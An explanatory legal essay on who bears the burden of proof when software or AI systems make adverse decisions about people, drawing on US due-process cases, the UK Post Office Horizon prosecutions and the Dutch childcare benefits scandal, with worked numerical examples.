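# Contestability and burden of proof when AI systems make adverse decisions about people

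## Who must prove what when the state decides against a person

A public authority makes an adverse decision when it takes something from a person or refuses them something, for example by stopping a benefit, demanding repayment of a debt, issuing a fine or turning down a claim. Legal systems have rules for finding out which adverse decisions are wrong. These rules cover what the authority must tell the person, who has to produce evidence, and who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

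Legislators and judges made most of these rules with human officials in mind. Agencies now give much of the work to software, which may be a simple program that compares two databases or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has learned patterns from past cases. When software makes all or most of a decision, the process is usually called automated decision-making. The question of who has to prove what remains, but it now arises in many more cases at once. One program can produce thousands of letters overnight, and every recipient then has to work out what the program did.

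### The terms, by way of a parking ticket

A $50 ticket on a windscreen is an ordinary adverse decision. It should also give the driver notice of what the city is deciding, on what grounds, and how to challenge it. A slip showing only an amount and a bank account would not be adequate notice.

Contestability is the driver's practical ability to challenge the ticket and get it cancelled if it is wrong. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024) defines it as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". A formal right to appeal can fall well short of that. In Chicago in the 1990s, a driver who lost before the city's hearing officer could appeal to a court, but filing cost $200 and the fine could not exceed $100. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this appeal "an illusory remedy"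 in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997).

Suppose the driver says that snow covered the no-parking sign, and by the time of the hearing nobody can tell whether it did. The burden of proof, or onus, determines who loses in that situation. The driver pays the fine if she bears the burden, but not if the city does. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence has to be. If the city only has to show that its case is more likely than not, a hearing officer who thinks it 60 percent likely that the sign was visible must uphold the ticket. Illinois treated parking violations as criminal until 1987. Under the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, the same officer would have to cancel the ticket.

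An evidential burden is lighter, requiring a party only to produce some evidence on a point before the other side has to answer it. A driver who says she sold the car the week before must show a receipt or similar evidence before the city has to look into the sale. A presumption is a fact that the law takes as true until someone produces evidence against it. Chicago made the ticket "prima facie evidence" of the violation, so the officer who wrote it did not have to appear, and a driver who offered no evidence against it lost.

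Who reviews the driver's evidence also matters. On merits review, an official or tribunal considers the facts afresh, including her photograph of the sign buried in snow, and can replace the decision. On judicial review, a court considers whether the decision was lawful. It might examine, for instance, whether the hearing officer refused to look at the photograph, but it usually does not decide whether snow covered the sign.

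### Two American cases

When American lawyers argue about how much procedure the state owes a person, they still use terms from two 1970s cases about government benefits. Both cases applied the constitutional rule that government may not take a person's property without "due process of law".

The earlier case began in New York City. A welfare caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified would discuss the doubts with them and then recommend stopping the payments. A supervisor who agreed sent the recipient a letter with reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. A full hearing was available only afterwards, and it was conceded in court that officials did not keep to the time limits. One of the twenty plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing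 treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he sued.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must hold a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. Welfare pays for food and housing, so stopping it during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The recipient must receive notice with detailed reasons and be able to speak to the person deciding and cross-examine adverse witnesses. The state must disclose the evidence it relies on so that the recipient can try to show it is untrue. The decision must be based on what was presented at the hearing, and the person who makes it must not have taken part in the original decision.

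The majority reasoned that a letter was not enough because many recipients could not write effectively, and someone writing a letter cannot see which point troubles the official and respond to it. It also thought the caseworker could not safely speak for the recipient, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts for the state's case. The majority accepted that its requirements would cost money and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It did not say who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

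Justice Black dissented. More than nine million Americans were receiving public assistance, and he argued that the state would now have to keep paying people it believed were cheating. He also complained that the majority had decided the case by balancing interests, so no one could know "what tomorrow's balance will be".

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), holding by six votes to two that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits. He had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability,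 but the payments stopped.

Justice Powell, writing for the majority, said courts must weigh three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure wrongly takes it away, and the probable value of any added safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the majority thought a disabled worker was likely to be less needy than a welfare recipient. Most of the evidence was written and came from doctors, which made an oral hearing less useful. A claimant's representative could also see the whole file.

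Eldridge could still ask the state agency for a fresh decision, then seek a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal further inside the agency. A person who won got back pay, but the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. A court reviewing the final decision had to accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supported them, even if it would have found otherwise.

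### The test as an inequality

The justices did not write their test as a formula. Posner came close in the Seventh Circuit's *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), a case about towed cars. He multiplied the value of the interest by the probability that a government error destroys it, and compared the product with the cost of the safeguard. Let V be the value of what the person stands to lose, p₀ the probability of losing it wrongly under the present procedure, p₁ the probability with the added safeguard, and C the safeguard's cost to the government per case. Due process then requires the safeguard when

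(p₀ − p₁) × V > C

In *Van Harken*, Posner calculated whether a procedural safeguard was worthwhile. Drivers wanted the ticketing officer at the hearing so that they could cross-examine him. The average fine was $55. Posner supposed that hearing officers wrongly upheld 5 percent of tickets without the police officer present, and that his presence would halve that figure. The expected benefit was therefore 0.025 × $55, or $1.38 per hearing. Each hearing an officer attended would take two hours of police time, which on Posner's assumptions came to 134,000 hours a year, the work of 67 full-time officers. The safeguard failed by a wide margin on these figures, though Posner admitted that the calculations were "inexact, to say the least".

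The first problem is that nobody observes p₀ directly. In *Mathews*, the two sides quoted reversal rates of 3.3 percent and 58.6 percent for the same program. The higher figure covered only people who had appealed past the first reconsideration, while the lower was an overall rate, which in effect counts every unchallenged decision as correct. The majority treated neither as decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. That reasoning is fair, but it left the error rate unknown. Counting unchallenged decisions as correct can be badly misleading. IRRPP's *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, a study of Chicago, found that drivers contested only 7 percent of the tickets the city had issued in error.

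V is not much easier. Back pay restores a year of lost benefits, but not the other losses Justice Brennan described in his dissent: a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge home, and creditors had repossessed the furniture, so the parents and children slept in one bed. The inequality also gives a dollar lost by that family the same weight as a dollar lost by the treasury. The legal scholar Mashaw made a broader objection the same year. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, he argued that the justices had concentrated on technique and neglected which values due process exists to protect.

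The quantities also change over time. Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, observed that many of the safeguards agencies adopted after the two cases were still in use almost unchanged, although a 1996 federal law had since given agencies strong incentives to cut the welfare rolls. An agency that gains by removing people may well wrongly remove more of them, which raises p₀. Replacing caseworkers with software could raise or lower it.

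### How a burden moves

A hearing lets a person answer the state's case, but it does not settle who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), decided eight days after *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the placing of the burden of proof is "rarely without consequence", but that outside criminal law the Constitution normally does not determine who bears it. In practice, the burden can shift by law, by a presumption, or without any change in the rules.

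Legislation can explicitly assign the burden of proof. American disability law gave the worker a "continuing burden" of showing that he was still disabled, so Eldridge had to prove his disability again when the agency reviewed his case. Britain did the opposite for war pensions. A 1943 warrant relieved claimants of any burden of proof and gave them the benefit of reasonable doubt, and a Scottish court concluded that the minister must therefore bear the burden. Lord Hope recounted this history in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a ruling by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court.

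A presumption shifts the burden less openly. The authority may still have to prove its case in principle, but one fact is assumed in its favor, as with Chicago's tickets, and the person has to rebut it. The rule in *Lavine* appeared to work this way. New York presumed that anyone who applied for welfare within 75 days of voluntarily leaving a job had left in order to get welfare, unless the applicant supplied evidence to the contrary. The benefit was about $3.10 a day plus a shelter allowance. The U.S. Supreme Court saw some force in the argument that nobody would quit a job for that amount, but it upheld the rule. Applicants already had to prove their eligibility on every point, so in the justices' view the presumption did not shift the burden of proof.

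The burden of proof can also shift without any change in the law. An agency that is legally required to prove a debt may ask someone for payslips from several years ago, then treat a missing payslip or the lack of a reply as confirmation and start collecting. The best-known case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2015 raised debts based on averaged income and left people to disprove them. Such a shift falls hardest on people who are least able to reply. Landau and colleagues list the obstacles for people on low incomes: no money for a lawyer, too few free legal services, confusing paperwork, and time away from work or caring for someone. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds letters that do not explain the decision and software whose workings the agency or its supplier treats as a trade secret. Proposals to make systems easier to challenge start from such obstacles.

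### Why claimants sometimes carry it

There are decent reasons to put the burden of proof on the claimant. Claimants usually know their own household, work history and health better than the agency does, and they often hold the documents. New York argued in *Lavine* that nobody knows an applicant's motive for leaving a job better than the applicant. An agency that had to disprove a claim to deny it would also pay many invalid ones, and it could not recover the money from people with no assets.

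These reasons apply only to what the person knows, and the judges in *Kerr* drew the line in roughly the same place. Mr Kerr, who lived on benefits, took responsibility for the funeral of a brother he had not seen in more than twenty years and claimed a state payment towards it. The rules excluded him if a sibling who had been equally close to the dead man was not on benefits. The department refused the claim after misreading the facts in an incorrect newspaper notice, and it never asked the questions that would have established the siblings' finances.

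Lord Hope described benefit claims as a joint inquiry with no formal burden on either side. If information is still missing, the claimant must supply the facts he knows, but the department has to ask for them, since it knows what the rules require. A department that relies on an exception has to prove it. Mr Kerr got his payment, but he might well have lost if he had carried the burden, because he did not know the finances of relatives he no longer spoke to. Baroness Hale, in a passage that the welfare-rights site rightsnet reproduces, added that the department must take the steps needed to trace information that it can get and the claimant cannot.

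Lord Hope also cited the general rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. A person who applies for a benefit asserts that she qualifies, but when an agency demands money back, it is the agency that asserts she owes it. An employer or a tax office often holds the records that would test the agency's assertion, such as payroll data. The case for putting the burden on the individual is therefore weaker for debts than for new claims.

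### One hundred thousand flagged people

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Software flags 100,000 people as overpaid, of whom 70,000 owe money and 30,000 owe nothing.

Suppose each person must disprove the debt. Of the 30,000 who owe nothing, 18,000 (60 percent) reply, and 14,400 of those (80 percent) succeed. The other 15,600 are left with debts they do not owe, 12,000 because they never replied and 3,600 because they replied and failed. If nobody who owes money succeeds in disputing it, the agency loses none of the 70,000 real debts.

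Now suppose the agency must prove the debt. It obtains payroll records in 90 percent of all cases and decides those correctly. It therefore clears 27,000 of the 30,000 people who owe nothing, and it cannot prove a debt against the other 3,000, so no one is charged a debt they don't owe. But the agency also lacks records for 7,000 of the 70,000 real debts, and those go uncollected.

| Who carries the burden | Wrong debts that stand | Real debts uncollected |
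|---|---|---|
| The person | 15,600 | 0 |
| The agency | 0 | 7,000 |

The software is equally accurate in both rows. Who has the burden of proof determines whether the losses from its errors fall on people who owe nothing or on public funds.

The result depends on the reply rate and on how often the agency can find records. If people answered wrong debt letters only 7 percent of the time, the rate at which Chicago drivers contest wrong tickets, 28,320 wrong debts would stand. If the agency could find records in fewer than about 78 percent of cases, the real debts it gave up would outnumber the wrong debts it avoided.

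The *Mathews* arithmetic can also be done in dollars. If every debt is $1,000, moving the burden to the agency spares people $15.6 million in wrong debts and loses the treasury $7 million in real ones, a net gain of $8.6 million. On these assumptions, the change is worth making as long as fetching and checking the records costs less than $86 per person flagged. Giving any value to hardship would raise that limit.

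## Britain from 1999: computer records presumed correct and the Post Office prosecutions

An agency that formally bears the burden of proof may still have little to prove if the court presumes that its computer is right. English criminal courts began to presume this in 2000, while the state-owned Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of those branches, soon saw shortfalls they could not explain. Elkington (2024) counts more than 900 people convicted of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on data from Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them, securing over 700 convictions from 2000 on, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

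### Section 69 and the case against it

Before 2000, criminal courts could not simply presume that a computer had been working properly. Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* required a party relying on a computer printout as evidence of what it stated to show two main things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any faults did not affect the document.

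Judges did not make this requirement hard to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working. Four years later it overruled a lower court and admitted a printout from a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. *The Law Commission and section 69* (Christie, 2023) quotes Lord Hoffmann's remark in that case that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly.

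The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, provisionally proposed abolishing section 69 in 1995 and recommended abolition in 1997. Its main reason was that most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from someone entering wrong data, and proof that the machine worked would not reveal a typing mistake. It also thought that advances in technology were making compliance harder, and that a party who had received a printout from somebody else's computer could not vouch for that computer. It found the section inconsistent as well, because a printout put directly before the court had to satisfy section 69, while an expert witness could rely on computer output that did not. The breath-test ruling resolved a fifth complaint, about how strictly the courts read the section.

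Section 69 was replaced by an old presumption that judges had applied to things like speedometers and traffic lights. A court would assume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was evidence to the contrary. The commission believed this "would work fairly", the Law Gazette reports, and said most of its respondents agreed.

Those respondents included the Post Office, the Inland Revenue, the telephone company BT, the Crown Prosecution Service and the trade department, all of them unlikely to be prosecuted themselves. In its letters to the commission, the Post Office (1995) called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" because the sub-postmaster was often the only person who used the branch computer, and so the only one who could testify that it had worked. Unless she confessed, the case might fail. This was a real problem for prosecutors,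 but removing the requirement meant that nobody had to testify about the computer. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for over fifteen years, told the House of Lords in 2026 that Parliament had repealed section 69 partly because the Post Office asked. The letters did support repeal, but the commission had proposed it before they arrived.

Christie, a software-testing consultant, thinks the commission misread its own sources, and two of the three main experts it cited have confirmed that it misrepresented them. He also objects to its reasoning, because obvious errors are usually noticed and corrected before they reach a courtroom, and the ones that get there are hidden. Horizon had such errors, including one that no user could have detected, which made the branch's account appear to balance while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which the sub-postmaster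 was liable.

Some critics of the presumption also criticise section 69. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither rule fits the way software behaves. Unlike a traffic light, a large program can handle nearly every transaction correctly and then fail when an unusual sequence of events reaches a faulty piece of code, so it is hard to give a useful yes-or-no answer about whether it was "operating properly" in a given month.

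Prosecutors also draw their cases from the accounts that show shortfalls, not from all accounts at random. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of a thousand. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 120, any given shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from a theft. These figures are invented, but they show why a system can be reliable enough to run a business on while its records are still poor evidence that a particular person stole.

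Parliament accepted the commission's advice in the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, and the repeal took effect on 14 April 2000. According to the Act's official notes, courts will presume that the computer was working properly if there is no evidence to the contrary, but if there is evidence that it "may not have been", the party relying on the record must prove that it was. The defendant therefore carries only an evidential burden, and on this wording a light one. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held almost all the evidence that could discharge it.

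### From a shortfall to a conviction

A sub-postmaster could owe the Post Office money long before any prosecution. Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and she then counted what was there. The standard contract made her responsible for losses caused by her own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by her assistants. In practice, the Post Office demanded that she make up any shortfall without first establishing that there had been a loss or what had caused it.

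At the end of each accounting period she had to declare the accounts correct to carry on trading. Horizon gave her no way to record that she disputed a figure. She could pay the difference at once or defer payment, but the Post Office treated the deferred amount as a debt unless she challenged it through a helpline and the Post Office accepted her challenge. Some people who could not pay declared cash that was not in the safe and hoped that the error would correct itself. That was false accounting, which the Post Office could prosecute without proving that anyone had stolen anything.

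If the case went to court, the prosecution produced the Horizon figures, which the court presumed correct. To rebut that presumption, the defendant needed evidence of a fault. Her terminal showed only a limited run of recent transactions at her branch. Fujitsu kept the full transaction logs, and she depended on the Post Office to request them. Fujitsu also kept the known error log, where its support staff recorded problems they had found, and the records of what its engineers had done to branch accounts from their own offices. For years the Post Office told sub-postmasters that nobody could alter their accounts remotely. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that she is unlikely to have without access to the system.

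Many defendants pleaded guilty without contesting the Horizon evidence. The Post Office often charged theft and false accounting together, then dropped the theft charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting. Defendants who accepted avoided a likely prison sentence, but no court examined Horizon in their cases.

Seema Misra took over the Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. She soon had shortfalls, which she tried to cover with borrowed money and takings from her shop. In January 2008 auditors found about £74,000 missing. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her trial opened at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

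She was better equipped than most defendants because she had a computing expert. But he could do little more than suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, since he did not have the records that would show whether it had. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data and asked the court to halt the case for lack of it, but the judges refused. The Post Office's expert was Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer with inside knowledge of the system. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a note about the bug that made branch accounts appear to balance when they did not. The note warned that the bug could affect cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but nobody told the defense.

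The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was eight weeks pregnant, and it was her son's tenth birthday. She collapsed when she heard the sentence, as Lord Arbuthnot recalled in the February 2026 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

Her case is hard to blame on the presumption alone. The Post Office called a witness to say that Horizon worked, so a court applying section 69 might well have admitted the same figures. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says there is no known sub-postmaster's case, civil or criminal, in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption may have done more harm before trial. A prosecutor who does not expect to have to prove that a system works has less reason to check it, and a defense lawyer with no evidence of a fault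 has more reason to advise a guilty plea. These effects seem likely, but nobody can say how many of the convictions they explain.

The Post Office also sued people who ran its branches for shortfalls in the civil courts, where section 69 had never applied. In these cases, the contract could shift the burden of proof to the person being sued, even without the presumption that computer records were correct. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, represented himself in the High Court and lost in 2007. The judge held that the accounts he had signed bound him unless he could show that they were wrong. He had to pay about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs, and went bankrupt.

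### The courts reverse themselves

It took a group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates and backed by commercial litigation funders, to get the evidence that Misra and Castleton had lacked. Mr Justice Fraser gave the two main judgments in *Bates v Post Office* in 2019.

In the March judgment, which dealt with the contracts, Fraser held that the Post Office owed sub-postmasters a duty of good faith, and that a shortfall on Horizon did not by itself create a debt under the standard contract. The Post Office had to show a real loss and, unless an assistant was responsible, that the sub-postmaster's negligence, carelessness or error had caused it. Sub-postmasters could still dispute accounts they had signed. The ruling therefore returned to the Post Office the burden of proof that Castleton had carried.

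In December, Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that its successor, though better, still had a significant number of bugs. These faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fraser compared the Post Office's faith in Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". During the litigation, the Post Office had resisted handing over the known error log and had questioned whether it existed.

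The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish, another long-standing campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending its position. A sub-postmaster accused of taking £20,000 could not have paid for a trial like this, yet she needed "evidence to the contrary" to rebut the presumption that the computer records were correct.

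The criminal courts followed on 23 April 2021, when the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants, including Misra, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. By insisting that Horizon was reliable, the company had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". It had treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a proven loss and left the accused to show that no loss had occurred. The court dismissed the other three appeals because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

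Individual appeals were slow, and many of those convicted did not want to return to court. By early 2024 the courts had quashed only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then took the unusual step of quashing the rest by legislation. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024 and cleared everyone in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who met its conditions on dates, offenses and prosecutor. They did not have to prove anything about their own branch. Scotland passed a similar law. Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people, which they preferred to leaving innocent people convicted because they could not or would not appeal.

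The Act does not cover cases brought by the benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support. Flinders (2026), in *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, reported in July that the department's review of those cases was running late. The Act also does not cover convictions based on Capture, a program on floppy disks that some branches used before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate Capture users, but the Post Office was still opposing the first appeal in June, according to Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026). That appeal concerns the conviction of a woman who has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

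The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025, covering the human cost of the scandal and the payment of redress. Williams reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal and that around 10,000 people were eligible for redress. He also found that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could produce errors, while the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

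By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 claimants. The burden of proof also made compensation hard to claim, because people had to document earnings and losses from ten or twenty years earlier, often after losing the business and its papers. The government responded by offering fixed sums to those who preferred not to go through an assessment: £600,000 for an overturned conviction, and £75,000 in the main schemes for people who had lost money without being convicted.

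### What should replace the presumption

Most people in the English debate now accept that the presumption describes software badly, but they disagree about what a prosecutor should have to do instead, and in how many cases.

The simplest proposal is to bring section 69 back. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to do so in February 2026. Lord Arbuthnot argued in support that every complex program has bugs, and that Fujitsu had a whole office correcting Horizon's. But section 69 was still in force in the 1990s, when branches used Capture, and it did not prevent the convictions now in dispute. Its test was whether the computer was working, and a witness who sincerely believed it was, or who kept quiet about known faults, could satisfy that test.

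Successive governments have raised a different objection, about the number of cases a change would affect. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative minister, said in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones gave nearly the same answer for Labour eight months later. A drink-driving case might need one witness for the breath-testing machine and another for the database that identified the car. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had raised the matter in two earlier bills, replied that if computer evidence is everywhere, that is all the more reason not to leave it "above the law".

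The volume objection is a good one against a duty to prove every device reliable in every case, but it has much less force against a duty that arises only when there is a real dispute. Chakrabarti's second amendment, in March 2026, proposed the more limited duty. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most speeding cases would meet one of the first two conditions, while Misra's case would have needed the third. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, also try to match the effort to the case, with three tiers of scrutiny and the burden on the prosecution.

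A party challenging computer evidence still needs grounds for doing so, and disclosure can supply them. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and eight colleagues, including Christie and Ladkin, sent the Ministry of Justice a plan it had requested, as IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) describes. Under the plan, the party relying on a system would first disclose the system's known bugs, its record of changes and any audits. That party would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents raised doubts or did not exist. The first stage would have given Misra's expert the material he lacked, and it should be fairly cheap for a business that already keeps an error log.

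The government conceded that changing the presumption would not prevent a party from misleading the court, according to National Technology News's *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that helped the defense, and it broke that duty. A duty to disclose a specific list of documents would still be harder to evade than a general one, because the defense would know what was missing.

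In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a formal review, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), asking whether the presumption was fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including output from accounting systems like Horizon, fraud-detection programs and AI. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyzer readouts. This would keep most everyday cases out of the new rule, but the distinction is not clear-cut, because a breathalyzer calculates its result from a sensor and a phone's software processes a photograph extensively before anybody sees it.

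The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but its page for the call still showed no government response on 9 September 2026. Meanwhile, Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression, after meeting the justice minister Baroness Levitt, that she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. She had also written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot pointed out that these requirements had not brought those countries' criminal courts to a halt.

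Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment because of the minister's assurances, so the presumption stayed in place. New rules could require earlier disclosure or make a challenge easier to bring, which might matter more to defendants than the wording of the presumption. In the same debate, Kidron asked how a person could make her case under any new process "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. Arbuthnot wanted the civil rules changed as well. The Criminal Procedure Rules would not help someone in Castleton's position, sued by a public body for a debt based on its own computer's figures.

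## The Netherlands from 2005: childcare benefits reclaimed in full over small gaps in proof

Dutch parents who lost childcare benefit rarely got to argue about whether a computer was right. They had to prove every part of their claim, and for years the tax office took back a whole year's benefit from those who could not prove one part. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by the end of 2025 the state had spent about €6.9 billion on putting it right.

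### Paid first, checked later

A 2005 act on means-tested benefits, known as the AWIR, moved childcare benefit from the social services to the tax office. Parents bought care from a registered center or childminder, and the state paid part of the cost, depending on their income. According to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional experts, parents estimated the next year's childcare costs and received an advance after minimal checks. The real checks came later, and demands for repayment could go back five years. Parents then had to prove the hours of care and show, with bank statements, that they had paid their own share.

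Many requests for proof came from a mass mailing. The tax office wrote to parents if their childcare provider sent no annual statement, or sent one that differed significantly from their claim. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary (a junior minister) in charge of redress, put the average at 193,000 such letters a year between 2007 and 2018, followed by 61,000 reminders. On average 87 percent of parents replied, so roughly 25,000 a year did not.

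The tax office thought Article 26 of the AWIR determined what happened next. Under that article, if a revision of the benefit produced an amount to recover, the parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". This makes her liable for the whole amount but does not fix how large it is. The tax office set the amount by treating a parent who could not prove the hours or her full contribution as having no right to any benefit for that year, even if she had acted in good faith. This became known as the "all or nothing" approach.

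In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state advances 80 percent, or €9,600, and the mother must pay the other €2,400 but can prove only €2,000 of it. Under the proportionate rule that replaced the all-or-nothing rule, the benefit is 80 percent of the costs she can show were paid.

| | All or nothing | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €0 | €11,600 |
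| Benefit due | €0 | €9,280 |
| Amount to repay | €9,600 | €320 |

If the same €400 is missing in each of five years, she owes €48,000 under the first rule and €1,600 under the second. Real debts could be larger. The Venice Commission describes cases in which the benefit was about €30,000 a year and the tax office reclaimed several years of it.

Even a careful parent can easily have small gaps in her proof. Suppose each month of care requires an invoice and a bank statement, and she has a 98 percent chance of finding any one of these papers years later. Her chance of finding all 24 for a year of care is only about 62 percent. If a month with a missing paper counts as unproved, she would repay about €3,700 on average under the all-or-nothing rule, against €380 under the proportionate rule. She bears the burden of proof under both rules, but they differ in how much she loses if she fails to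 meet it.

### Statute, software and officials

Parliament could have softened the rule when it passed the AWIR. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, warned against adopting the act without a hardship clause. The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts, pointed out that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a narrow clause that covered only the test of a family's assets, and did not pass a broader one until the summer of 2020. Even so, Article 26 did not require the tax office to reclaim benefits in full, since judges later interpreted the same text as allowing proportionate recovery.

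Software mattered most in deciding whose papers officials examined. From 2011 the tax office had a computer system that could run large-scale checks. It included a risk model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and citizenship was one of its indicators. The model selected applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of citizenship was discriminatory and broke European data protection law.

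Discriminatory selection and the all-or-nothing rule each made the other more harmful. Suppose one family in ten has a small gap in its papers, whatever its nationality, and the model sends 30 percent of foreign families for checking but only 10 percent of Dutch ones. 3 percent of the foreign families would then lose a year's benefit, against 1 percent of the Dutch. A proportionate rule would have left the discrimination in place, but the selected families would have lost far less money.

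Officials did a great deal without the model. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal ring had recruited people to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits and then go home. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax office set up an anti-fraud team. In an investigation of one childminding agency, known as the CAF 11 investigation, the team stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents on the working assumption that 80 percent of them were "bad" and 20 percent "good". The team found no fraud. Complaints went through a call center, and staff seem to have been told since 2013 not to help the parents concerned.

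Officials also labeled some parents "intent or gross negligence", which could bar them from a personal payment plan or a debt settlement. The mother in the example could then have to pay €9,600 at once or face collection. Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office labeled some 25,000 to 35,000 people this way, and a later count found 94 percent of the labels unjustified. That count included cases where officials had not properly recorded a reason or told the parent what it was. It therefore shows that the tax office made a serious accusation without the evidence to support it, but not that 94 percent of the people labeled were honest.

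The tax office also controlled the evidence. The Venice Commission notes that the office seems to have kept general instructions out of the case files it gave the courts. In 2017 the tax office's chief legal adviser, Palmen, warned in an internal memo of serious problems, but parliament did not see the full text until December 2020. Palmen is now responsible for redress.

### Why the courts let it stand

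Some parents won in the lower administrative courts, but the tax office appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes. That court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, even though the Council's advisory division had already warned that the law lacked a hardship clause.

A hearing was of limited use under this case law. Judges asked whether the parent had proved that she had paid her full share, and often she could not prove it. It would have helped her if they had asked whether a gap of €400 could justify a debt of €9,600, but the highest court's interpretation of the law did not allow that. The Dutch constitution also forbids judges to test acts of parliament against it, but this only partly excuses them, because they could have interpreted the act differently without striking anything down.

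On 23 October 2019, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State held in two judgments that a parent could keep benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove she had paid, and that the tax office had to consider whether full recovery was disproportionate. More than two years earlier, the National Ombudsman had criticized the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case.

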